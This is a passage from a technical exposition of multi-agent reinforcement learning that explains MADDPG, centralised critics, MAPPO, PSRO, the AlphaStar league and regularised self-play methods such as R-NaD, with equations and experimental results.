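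The proposition as printed has a slip in its reward, which the team receives whenever all the agents choose the same action, whether 0 or 1. When each agent is equally likely to choose 0 or 1, the incentives towards all zeros and all ones cancel out, so the true gradient is zero and there is no right direction to step in. The proof uses a reward for all ones only, and the result holds for that reward.

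The gradient estimate gets noisier as $N$ grows only relative to the size of the gradient. The variance of the estimate falls, because nearly all the estimates are zero, but the gradient shrinks faster. The ratio of the estimate's mean to its standard deviation drops from 0.58 with two agents to 0.03 with ten.

### How MADDPG works

MADDPG follows a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including every agent's observations. Once deployed, each agent has only its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea to research on planning for teams in the early 2000s, and before that to theories of team decisions from the 1950s.

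Actor-critic methods suit this scheme because only the actor is needed after training. In Q-learning, the agent uses its value estimates to pick actions, so those estimates can't rely on information that is unavailable after training.

MADDPG extends DDPG, a single-agent method whose actor outputs a single action, such as an amount of thrust, instead of a probability for each action. Agent $i$ has an actor $\mu_i(o_i)$, which takes only the agent's own observation, and a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which takes the observations $\mathbf{o} = (o_1, \dots, o_N)$ and actions of all the agents. Since each agent has its own critic, the agents can have different or even opposite rewards. COMA, which other researchers developed at the same time, has one critic for a whole team.

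At each time step, every agent takes the action its actor outputs, plus random noise for exploration. A shared buffer stores all agents' observations, actions, rewards and next observations. Training then repeats three updates for each agent.

The critic learns by reducing its squared error against a target:

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(\mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_N) - z_i)^2\big], \qquad z_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'\big(\mathbf{o}', \mu_1'(o_1'), \dots, \mu_N'(o_N')\big).$$

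The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, assuming that every agent acts there as its policy now prescribes.

The actor then moves in the direction that the critic rates more highly:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\big].$$

The actor's update applies the chain rule. If a pursuing drone's critic estimates that slightly more thrust would raise the return, the update changes the actor's weights so that the actor outputs slightly more thrust in that situation.

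The primed networks in the target are slowly updated copies of the main ones. After each update, $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$ with $\tau = 0.01$, so a copy takes about 69 updates to close half the gap to its main network. Without these copies, every change in the critic's weights would take full effect at once in the target it is trained to match.

The argument for giving the critic everyone's actions is an identity:

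$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

Given the current state and every agent's action, the next state doesn't depend on the policies that chose those actions. In matching pennies, "player 1 showed heads, player 2 showed tails, player 1 lost" stays true however player 2 later plays. Old samples therefore remain correct as the policies change, so MADDPG can keep a replay buffer of a million steps.

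The critic's target requires the other agents' policies. If these aren't available, agent $i$ can learn a model of each other agent $j$'s policy by fitting it to $j$'s observations and actions in the buffer. A small entropy bonus (weight 0.001) keeps the model from becoming overconfident. Fitting takes one extra gradient step before each critic update. Because it still requires agent $j$'s observations, the method is better suited to a simulator than to settings where rivals keep their data private.

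Finally, Lowe and colleagues worried that agents in competitive games would overfit to their current opponents. They gave each agent $K$ sub-policies, each with its own replay buffer, and picked one at random for each episode, so that an opponent has to cope with all of them.

### What the experiments found

The test games take place in a "particle world", a flat square in which simple agents move around landmarks and sometimes send messages.

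In the cooperative communication task, a speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target but can't move. A listener can move but doesn't know the target. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time with MADDPG and 32.0% with DDPG. The other baselines ranged from 24.8% for DQN (deep Q-learning) to 13.6% for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. A listener that picked a landmark at random would be right a third of the time. The baseline listeners learned to ignore the speaker and head for the middle of the three landmarks.

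Lowe and colleagues suggest that the speaker had no consistent signal to learn from, because it lost reward for a correct message whenever the listener went the wrong way. When they simplified the task so that the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in one step, ordinary policy gradient methods learned it.

For the competitive games, they trained teams and opponents with each method, then matched them in different combinations. In predator-prey, three slow predators chase one faster prey. In physical deception, two agents try to reach a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which landmark is the target. In covert communication, Alice sends Bob a message using a shared key while Eve listens in. The last two rows give the team's success rate minus the opponent's, in percentage points.

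| Game | MADDPG team, DDPG opponent | DDPG team, MADDPG opponent | Both MADDPG | Both DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, prey 30% faster (collisions per episode) | 16.1 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| Predator-prey, prey twice as fast | 0.405 | 0.298 | 0.202 | 0.321 |
| Physical deception | 75.8 | 9.9 | 55.2 | 36.1 |
| Covert communication | 52.4 | 1.0 | 44.4 | 25.1 |

"Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments" highlights its covert communication result against an Eve trained with DDPG. Bob's success rate at reconstructing Alice's message exceeds Eve's by 52.4 percentage points when Alice and Bob are trained with MADDPG, and by 25.1 when they are trained with DDPG. The difference between the two methods is larger against an Eve trained with MADDPG, where Bob's lead is 44.4 points with MADDPG and 1.0 with DDPG.

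MADDPG's lead over DDPG is not uniform. With the faster prey, DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators did (0.298 against 0.202), although collisions were rare and this game had only three training runs. In cooperative navigation, where agents must cover all the landmarks without colliding, three MADDPG agents had 0.209 collisions per episode against 0.375 for DDPG. With six agents, MADDPG had 1.366 collisions and DDPG 1.585, and their average distances to the landmarks were almost identical.

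The learned models of other agents worked as well as the true policies in cooperative communication, even though the speaker's model of the listener was quite inaccurate.

Each ensemble had $K = 2$ policies in predator-prey and $K = 3$ in the other games. Ensembles helped the lone adversary most. In physical deception, an adversary with an ensemble spent 5.55 frames at the goal against single-policy agents, compared with 4.25 for a single-policy adversary. Predators touched an ensemble prey 0.125 times per episode and a single-policy prey 0.201 times. The cooperating agents gained less. In physical deception, their ensembles reduced a single-policy adversary's time at the goal from 4.25 frames to 4.10. Later methods applied the same idea with much larger pools of opponents.

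### What the critic leaves unsolved

Some surveys drew a strong conclusion from the identity. According to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a critic with full information no longer has a non-stationarity problem. Papoudakis and colleagues wrote in the same year that, with such a critic, each agent perceives its environment as stationary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the claim for the training phase.

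This claim is too strong because the identity covers only one step. The critic estimates the whole return, and everything after the next state depends on how the other agents will act. A stored step from the drone chase still gives the right next positions a week later, but whether the pursuer goes on to catch the evader depends on how well the evader now dodges. MADDPG recomputes its target with the latest target policies, so the critic can follow these changes, but the value it estimates keeps changing. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) makes a related objection that the critic learns only from samples of the other agents' behaviour, so it needs many more samples when their policies change fast.

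There is a deeper problem, which even a perfect critic doesn't solve. Matching pennies lasts one round, so the true value of each pair of actions never changes. Suppose player 1's critic has learned these values exactly. Averaged over player 2's choices, heads is worth $y$ and tails is worth $-y$, and since player 1 shows heads with probability $(1+x)/2$, its gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}y - \tfrac{1}{2}(-y) = y.$$

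That is the naive learner's gradient. Player 2's gradient is $-x$ by the same calculation, so the players follow the same outward spiral as before. The critic gives the exact value of each pair of actions, but neither player's update accounts for the move the other is about to make.

Replay can make the spiral faster. As *FACMAC* (2020) points out, MADDPG's actor update recomputes the agent's own action but takes the other agents' actions from the buffer. If each player outputs its $x$ or $y$ directly as a continuous action, with payoff $xy$, player 1's gradient is an old value of $y$. When that value is just one update old, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.029 per step at $s = 0.1$, instead of 1.01. *FACMAC* also argues that in cooperative teams, agents that treat their partners' old actions as fixed can settle on a poor joint policy that none of them can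 improve by changing only its own policy. Its method takes every agent's action from the current policies and optimises over all of them together.

*Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sidahmed and Chavdarova, 2024) kept MADDPG's critics but changed the optimiser to counter the rotation, using either extragradient or lookahead. Lookahead saves a snapshot of the networks, trains normally for a while, then pulls the weights part of the way back to the snapshot. If the weights are moving in a circle, this pull cuts across it. In the $xy$ game at $s = 0.1$, a pair that starts 0.4 from the equilibrium ends up roughly 0.035 from it after 31 steps, about half a lap, and a pull halfway back. These versions got closer to equilibrium than standard training in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, and improved teamwork in predator-prey.

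### Does seeing everything help a team?

This approach was always likely to struggle in competitive games. Most researchers use it for teams, where the case for a centralised critic seemed so obvious that nobody tested it carefully for several years. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of critic, keeping everything else the same.

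They proved that once both kinds of critic have converged for the current policies, the actors' expected gradients are equal. Write $h_i$ for agent $i$'s history of observations and actions. The decentralised critic's value is simply the centralised critic's value averaged over what the partners saw and did:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{h_j, a_j}\big[Q(h_i, h_j, a_i, a_j)\big].$$

With a centralised critic, the same averaging happens later, over the samples in the actor's update, so the variance of that update is at least as large as with a decentralised critic.

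"Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the difference with a "Morning Game". Agent 1 picks a food and agent 2 picks a drink, at first with equal probability for each option. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and any other combination earns 0. When agent 1 picks cereal, the centralised critic returns 3 if the drink is milk and 0 if it is vodka, so the size of agent 1's update depends on the drink. The decentralised critic averages over the two drinks and always returns 1.5, so the update always has the same size.

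In Lowe and colleagues' all-ones game, a perfect centralised critic returns zero unless every agent chose 1, so with ten agents that each choose 1 half the time, only one sampled policy update in 1,024 is useful. A perfect decentralised critic gives choosing 1 a value of $0.5^{9}$ regardless of the others' actions, so the update almost always points the right way, failing only when no agent chose 1. The noise remains, but it moves from the actor's training to the critic's, because the critic first has to learn this tiny value from rare successes.

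Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off between centralised and decentralised critics. A centralised critic learns faster and with less bias because unseen actions don't make its targets fluctuate, but a decentralised critic gives steadier policy updates. Critics never fully converge in practice, so which effect matters more depends on the task.

The climbing game shows why better information doesn't bring better coordination. A centralised critic quickly learns that the players receive a reward of 11 when both choose action 1. But against a partner choosing at random, action 1 averages −6.3, so the actor becomes less likely to choose it. In 50 runs per method, both designs converged on both players choosing action 3, which gives a reward of 5. A single controller choosing for both players always found the joint action that gives 11.

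On most of the benchmarks, including StarCraft battles, the two designs performed about equally. Where they differed, the centralised critic was usually less stable. In Capture Target, where two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, agents with the centralised critic did worse relative to the other design as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger, and can listen for clues before opening. They receive a reward of 20 if both open the treasure door at the same time, and a penalty of 100 if they open different doors. Agents with the centralised critic stopped listening and opened a prearranged door immediately.

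These experiments gave both critics the agents' histories. Many published methods instead give the critic the simulator's true state, which can do real harm according to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Listening doesn't move the tiger, so a critic given only the true state assigns the same value before and after listening, and listening appears only to reduce reward.

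The theorem covers stochastic policies that learn from fresh data in cooperative games, so it doesn't directly describe MADDPG, which uses deterministic policies and a replay buffer. In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) showed that the excess variance of sampled updates from a centralised critic grows linearly with the number of agents. They reduced it by subtracting a baseline from the critic's estimate. COMA had already done something similar, subtracting the average value of the agent's alternative actions with its partners' actions held fixed.

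### MAPPO and the weak baselines of 2017

If the two kinds of critic are so close, MADDPG's 84% against 32% needs another explanation. Stale replay data may account for some of the gap with DDPG and DQN, but REINFORCE doesn't use a buffer and did worse than either.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, reran the cooperative particle games with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard single-agent method. PPO collects a fresh batch of experience, trains on it a few times and throws it away. It also limits how far the policy moves on each batch. If $r$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and $A$ is its advantage, the actor maximises

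$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had probability 0.5 and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.6.

They tested two versions: IPPO, whose critics each see only their own agent's observation, and MAPPO, whose critic sees global information. They also retuned MADDPG with an equally large search over settings. MAPPO beat MADDPG on the speaker-and-listener task. IPPO, an independent learner, matched or beat the centralised off-policy methods, or came close, across the three games, though it finished slightly below MAPPO on two of them. The 2017 baselines therefore seem to have failed more because of their algorithms and tuning than because they lacked central information.

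MAPPO's critic estimates the value of a state, $V(s)$, and doesn't take the agents' actions as input, so the identity behind MADDPG doesn't contribute to MAPPO's success.

Global information helped in some tasks. In a StarCraft battle of 27 marines against 30, MAPPO won 93.8% of games and IPPO won 69.5%. QMix, which combines the agents' separate action values into one team value, won 39.1%. On most StarCraft maps, though, MAPPO and IPPO were nearly level. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's hand but their own, MAPPO scored 23.89 and IPPO 24.00 with two players. With five players, MAPPO scored 23.04 and IPPO 20.75.

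Joining all the agents' observations into one long input, as MADDPG does, worked badly on StarCraft maps with many agents. Combining global features with the agent's own local features worked better.

Yu and colleagues also found that reusing data too often hurt performance. Fifteen training passes over each batch consistently produced worse policies on hard StarCraft maps, while five or ten worked well. They guess that non-stationarity is the reason, because small policy changes give the other agents and the critic time to adjust. This would also explain why clip values of 0.2 and above often did worse than smaller ones. If so, PPO handles co-learning partly by limiting how fast the agents' policies change.

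All of their games were cooperative with discrete actions, so the results don't show how MAPPO would do in a contest between learners.

### Training against the worst case

For competitive games, Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, changed what MADDPG optimises. Each agent trains as if the others will choose the actions that hurt it most. Finding those actions exactly is too expensive, so the method takes a single gradient step from the others' actual actions:

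$$a_j^\star = a_j - \alpha_j \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(\mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_N), \qquad j \neq i.$$

The critic's target and the actor's gradient both use the shifted actions $a_j^\star$. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary MADDPG.

In the $xy$ game with up-to-date actions, the shift changes player 1's gradient from $y$ to $y - \alpha x$ and player 2's from $-x$ to $-x - \alpha y$. When $\alpha$ equals the step size, this is the extragradient update, which converges. At a step size of 0.1, the players spiral inward with $\alpha = 0.1$ but still spiral outward with $\alpha = 0.01$. In practice, Li and colleagues rescale the shift to a fixed size or in proportion to the action, because the raw gradients varied too much for stable training.

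Tests of the method used four mixed games from the particle world. In all four, minimax agents facing MADDPG adversaries scored best, and MADDPG agents facing minimax adversaries scored worst.

In a second, tougher test, they froze the trained agents and trained a new adversary from scratch whose only reward was the agents' loss. This comes close to measuring exploitability, and the minimax agents kept a higher reward in every game. However, a single gradient step only accounts for opponents who play slightly differently, and the authors warn that an opponent with a drastically different strategy can still cause problems.

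### Where centralised critics stand now

MADDPG helped popularise centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach in cooperative multi-agent learning. Amato wrote at the end of 2024 that MADDPG itself is no longer widely used, although other methods have adopted its centralised critic extensively. He says the same of COMA, which newer methods tend to outperform.

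MADDPG is still used in applied work, usually with modifications. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists it as a prominent algorithm, and *QoE-Aware Service Function Chain Orchestration in Space-Air-Ground Integrated Networks for In-Flight Internet* (2026) presents a variant for managing internet connections on aircraft. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) adds importance sampling, the same type of correction that Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues had used for stale data.

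Lowe and colleagues acknowledged that the critic's input grows with the number of agents, and suggested a critic that considers only nearby agents. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, built one that takes input from only the $k$ closest agents, so its input size stays fixed as agents are added. It matched or beat MADDPG in the particle world and learned faster in the cooperative games.

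For a new cooperative project, the choice is now more often between MAPPO and IPPO. *EU-ETS under attack* (2026), a study of carbon price suppression in Europe's power sector, describes the trade-off. IPPO is simpler, has fewer settings to tune and scales better when observations are large, because no single network grows with the number of agents. But it doesn't guarantee that each agent gets the right share of credit for a joint result, which makes learning harder.

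## Past opponents and regularisation in zero-sum self-play

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest copy can keep winning forever without getting better. If it starts by always playing rock and repeatedly switches to the best reply, it will play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, yet the fourth is identical to the first. The agent also forgets how to beat earlier versions, so once it plays scissors, it loses every game to its original, rock-playing version.

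Games like this are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Large games also contain such loops. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, an army may beat one opponent but lose to a second that the first opponent would have beaten. A network trained only against its latest opponent gets no practice against older strategies, so it can lose the ability to beat them.

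Fictitious play (1951) has the agent reply to all past versions instead of only the latest one. If the first two versions played rock and paper, the pool of past versions holds one of each. Against that pool, paper scores 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the next version plays paper again. Scissors becomes the best reply only once the pool holds more paper. The newest version still cycles, but the mixture of all versions approaches the equilibrium, which is one third of each action. To play that mixture, the agent picks a stored version at random before each game.

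### How far back to sample

With neural networks, the same idea means choosing which stored opponents to train against. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) on simulated bodies in a 3D physics engine, including a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17. In the sumo game, a body wins by knocking the other down or pushing it out of a ring. In a penalty shoot-out, one humanoid kicks a ball at a goal that another defends.

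The winner earns 1,000 points and the loser loses 1,000. The agents first earned small rewards for skills such as standing and moving forward, because random movement almost never wins. These rewards fell to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training. The kicker eventually learned to feint left and right before shooting, though it was never rewarded for feinting.

Training against the newest opponent went badly. When two ants raced to opposite goals, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew each opponent at random from versions between $\delta v$ and $v$, where $v$ is the number of the latest version. At $\delta = 1$ the learner meets only the latest opponent, and at $\delta = 0$ it meets the whole history. They trained sumo agents with four values of $\delta$ and played them against one another:

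| Opponents in training | Humanoid, average win rate | Ant, average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only ($\delta = 1$) | 25% | 34% |
| Newest fifth ($\delta = 0.8$) | 40% | 36% |
| Newer half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history ($\delta = 0$) | 35% | 50% |

The average win rates are mostly below 50% because some games ended in draws. The latest version of the opponent was the worst choice for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best choice differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over, so the learner gains nothing from playing against it.

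A pool of one agent's past versions can still be too narrow, because they all come from the same starting network. Agents trained for a long time did well against their usual opponent but worse against one trained from a different random start. Training three policies together, each playing the others and their past versions, clearly improved the humanoid agents but made little difference for the ants. MADDPG used ensembles of two or three sub-policies for the same purpose.

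### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Uniform sampling gives weak old opponents as much training time as strong ones. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed choosing opponents by solving a small game between the stored policies. Their method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), keeps a table of how each stored policy performs against each of the others. They call a newly trained policy that approximates a best response an "oracle".

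Rock-paper-scissors shows the steps, with each entry giving the row policy's average payoff:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

1. Each player starts with one policy, say always rock, so the table has a single entry of 0.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning against rock finds paper. Simulated games between the stored policies fill in the top-left two-by-two block.
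3. The algorithm solves that block as a game in its own right. Its equilibrium is paper against paper, so the next learner trains against paper and finds scissors.
4. The full table's equilibrium is one third of each. No new policy gains anything against this mixture, so the process has reached the equilibrium of the original game.

In a large game, each entry in the table is an average over many simulated matches, and each policy is a network that plays the whole game. While a learner trains, its opponents stay frozen. The process produces a mixture of networks, and the agent draws one before each game.

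Different rules for choosing the opponent mixture reproduce several older methods. Putting all the weight on the previous policy gives iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Weighting all stored policies equally gives fictitious play. Using the equilibrium of the table as the mixture gives the double oracle algorithm from 2003, and putting all the weight on the opponent that is still learning gives independent learning.

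Under the equilibrium rule, a learner gets no practice against policies outside the equilibrium, so it may do badly against them later. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guaranteed every stored policy a minimum share of the games.

Their measure of overfitting to training partners is joint-policy correlation. They trained the same pair of agents several times with different random seeds, then matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. If $\bar D$ is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ that of pairs from different runs, the loss is

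$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" tested independent learners in a laser tag game. An agent earns a point for hitting the other agent twice, which sends that agent back to a starting point. The tagged agent loses no points, so the game isn't zero-sum. On the smallest map, agents earned an average of 30.44 points with the partner they had trained with and 20.03 with a partner from a separate training run, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where each agent saw less of the arena, the loss was 71.7%.

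Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, a parallel version of PSRO, trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, each against mixtures of the levels below. With ten levels it cut these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. On the larger map, pairs that trained together scored slightly lower than independent learners (18.72 against 20.15), but pairs that had not trained together scored almost three times as high (15.90 against 5.71). Most of the benefit came from the first five levels, which brought the loss down to 15.6%. In an apple-collecting game, where the agents hardly need to react to each other, independent learners lost only 0.3%.

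In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, PSRO ended further from an equilibrium than neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains one network to reply to opponents and a second to imitate its own average play. PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first but then levelled off, while NFSP went on to a lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because PSRO chooses a whole policy before the game, whereas NFSP can learn how often to bluff in each situation. However, PSRO's policies won more against weak fixed opponents.

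The method also requires a lot of computation. Every new policy needs a full training run, and a table for $n$ players with $K$ policies each has $K^n$ entries. With ten policies each, two players have 100 match-ups and four players have 10,000.

### The AlphaStar league

The largest system built on a pool is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. A game lasts about ten minutes and requires thousands of actions, with part of the map hidden. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar's networks first by having them imitate human games, then by having them play in a league of agents with three roles.

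DeepMind wanted to deploy the main agents, which play against a mixture of the current main agents and frozen past players. Main exploiters play mostly against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Since a main exploiter only has to beat a few opponents, it can use a risky strategy that would fail against other opponents. League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Both kinds of exploiter regularly restart from the network that imitates humans, which makes them more likely to find new weaknesses. The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and created almost 900 distinct players over 44 days.

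Prioritised fictitious self-play gives each stored player a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the probability that the learner beats that player. The net-carrying drones used the same form with $p = 2$. Suppose a learner always beats 99 of its 100 stored opponents and always loses to the last. With uniform sampling, it would win 99% of its games but play only one game in a hundred against the opponent it loses to. With prioritised weights, it would play every game against that opponent.

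This can go wrong when the hardest opponents are far too strong, because a learner that always loses gets little signal to learn from. Struggling exploiters therefore use the weight $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of similar strength. If an exploiter's win probabilities against three opponents are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this rule gives those opponents 21%, 58% and 21% of its games, while the hard rule with $p = 2$ gives them 1%, 23% and 76%.

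A main agent plays 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against past players chosen by the hard rule. To guard against forgetting, it plays the remaining 15% against old main agents that it can no longer beat and against past exploiters.

Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed in a smaller setting, with one map, one match-up and ten billion training steps. They scored main agents by Elo on a set of test opponents:

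| League | Test Elo of main agents | League's resistance to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

Removing both kinds of exploiter cost 284 Elo points. A player with a lead of that size should win about 84% of games.

A second comparison measured overall strength separately from the ability to beat past versions. Main agents trained only against current agents had an Elo of 1519, close to the 1540 of agents that also played past versions. But their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that trained against past players. Agents that sampled past opponents uniformly also did well against past versions but had an Elo of only 1143, presumably because they played so many games against opponents they could already beat.

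Human data mattered even more than the league. Without human data, agents reached an Elo of only 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot. Random exploration in StarCraft is very unlikely to find a sound army, so a pool of self-taught agents would have had little variety.

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study them, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the ratings don't measure how well the agents would do against opponents who played them repeatedly.

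Few others had the computing resources for this approach. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The system could generate training data at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and consume it at 1/30.

### Adding a penalty instead

Opponent pools leave the learner's objective alone and change whom it plays. One can also keep the newest opponent and change the objective. In the $xy$ game from matching pennies, where simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards, suppose each player pays a penalty of strength $t$ for moving away from 50/50. Player 1 maximises $xy - \frac{t}{2}x^2$ and player 2 maximises $-xy - \frac{t}{2}y^2$. The updates become

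$$x' = x + s\,(y - t\,x), \qquad y' = y - s\,(x + t\,y),$$

and the squared distance from equilibrium changes by

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = \big[(1 - st)^2 + s^2\big]\,(x^2 + y^2).$$

With $s = t = 0.1$, the factor is 0.9901 per step instead of 1.01. A pair that starts 0.4 from the equilibrium is 0.24 away after 100 steps. This matches the extragradient method, but neither player has to take a trial step.

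The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. The factor is below 1 only if $s < 2t/(1+t^2)$, which allows steps up to about 0.2 when $t = 0.1$ but only 0.02 when $t = 0.01$. Weakening the penalty during training therefore requires shrinking the steps too.

In this game the penalty pulls towards the equilibrium because the equilibrium is 50/50, which is not usually the case. Suppose instead that player 1 wins 0.25 if both coins show heads and 2.25 if both show tails, and loses 0.75 if they differ. Player 1's payoff is then $4(x - 0.75)(y - 0.75)$, and at equilibrium both players show heads 75% of the time. With $t = 0.1$ the penalised players still converge, but player 1 settles at 72% heads and player 2 at 77%.

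Repeatedly moving the centre of the penalty removes this error. Once the players converge, the penalty is re-centred from 50/50 to the point they reached, and they converge again. In this game each round multiplies the distance to the true equilibrium by $t/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which is about 0.1 here, so the distance falls from 0.71 to 0.07, 0.007 and then 0.0007. With a stronger penalty, the players converge faster within each round but make less progress between rounds. At $t = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, the squared distance to the round's resting point is multiplied by 0.82 per step, but each new reference removes only 29% of the remaining distance to the true equilibrium.

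### Regularised Nash dynamics

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, turned this idea into a method for games with many moves and hidden information. They first proved that the cycling Mertikopoulos and colleagues had found in one-shot games also occurs in sequential games, when the players follow the same family of learning rules and the equilibrium uses every action.

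Their remedy changes the reward. Let $\rho$ be a reference policy for each player. When player 1 takes action $a_1$ and player 2 takes $a_2$, player 1 receives

$$r_1(a_1, a_2) - t \log\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\rho_1(a_1)} + t \log\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\rho_2(a_2)}.$$

A player loses reward for taking an action more often than the reference policy does, and its opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. In continuous time, learning on this reward converges exponentially fast to the modified game's unique equilibrium, at a rate proportional to $t$. Using that equilibrium as the next reference and repeating the process gives a sequence of policies that converges to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof requires every equilibrium to use all the actions, though Perolat and colleagues conjecture that the result holds more widely.

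They tried two versions on Leduc poker. One gradually weakened the penalty towards a small value and reached a NashConv (the two players' combined gain from switching to best replies) of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for NFSP. When they weakened the penalty too far, training could diverge, as the condition on $s$ and $t$ would suggest. The other version kept the penalty fixed and moved the reference every 75,000 steps. It worked with much stronger penalties, so the penalty's strength needed less careful tuning.

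Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, scaled this up under the name regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). Their illustration is ordinary matching pennies with $t = 0.2$ and a bad starting reference that has both players showing heads 99.9% of the time. At each round's resting point, a player's policy satisfies

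$$\pi(a) \propto \rho(a)\, e^{Q(a)/t},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. The first round ends with player 1 at 89.6% heads and player 2 at 26.3%. Solving the same equations again gives about 47% and 39% after the second round and 48% and 50% after the third. After the fourth, both are within half a percentage point of 50/50.

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are about $10^{66}$ possible pairs of starting arrangements, against about a thousand possibilities for the hidden cards in two-player Texas hold'em, and the search methods that worked in poker can't handle so many. Perolat and colleagues therefore built DeepNash, an agent that used no search. A single network learned to place and move the pieces. After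 a fixed number of updates, its current policy gradually replaced the reference policy, so that the reward didn't change suddenly.

A policy network gives every legal move some probability, so even a well-trained one occasionally makes a terrible move. The researchers who built DeepNash, a Stratego program, dealt with this by setting very small probabilities to zero late in training and during play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, which put it third in the site's rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs.

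### Magnetic mirror descent and the return of PPO

R-NaD still works in rounds, with a reference that the designer has to schedule. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a simpler algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. With $\pi_k$ as the current policy and $q$ as the estimated action values, the next policy is

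$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_k).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they differ. The first term seeks reward. The second pulls the policy towards a reference $\rho$, the "magnet", and the third limits how far one update can move it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

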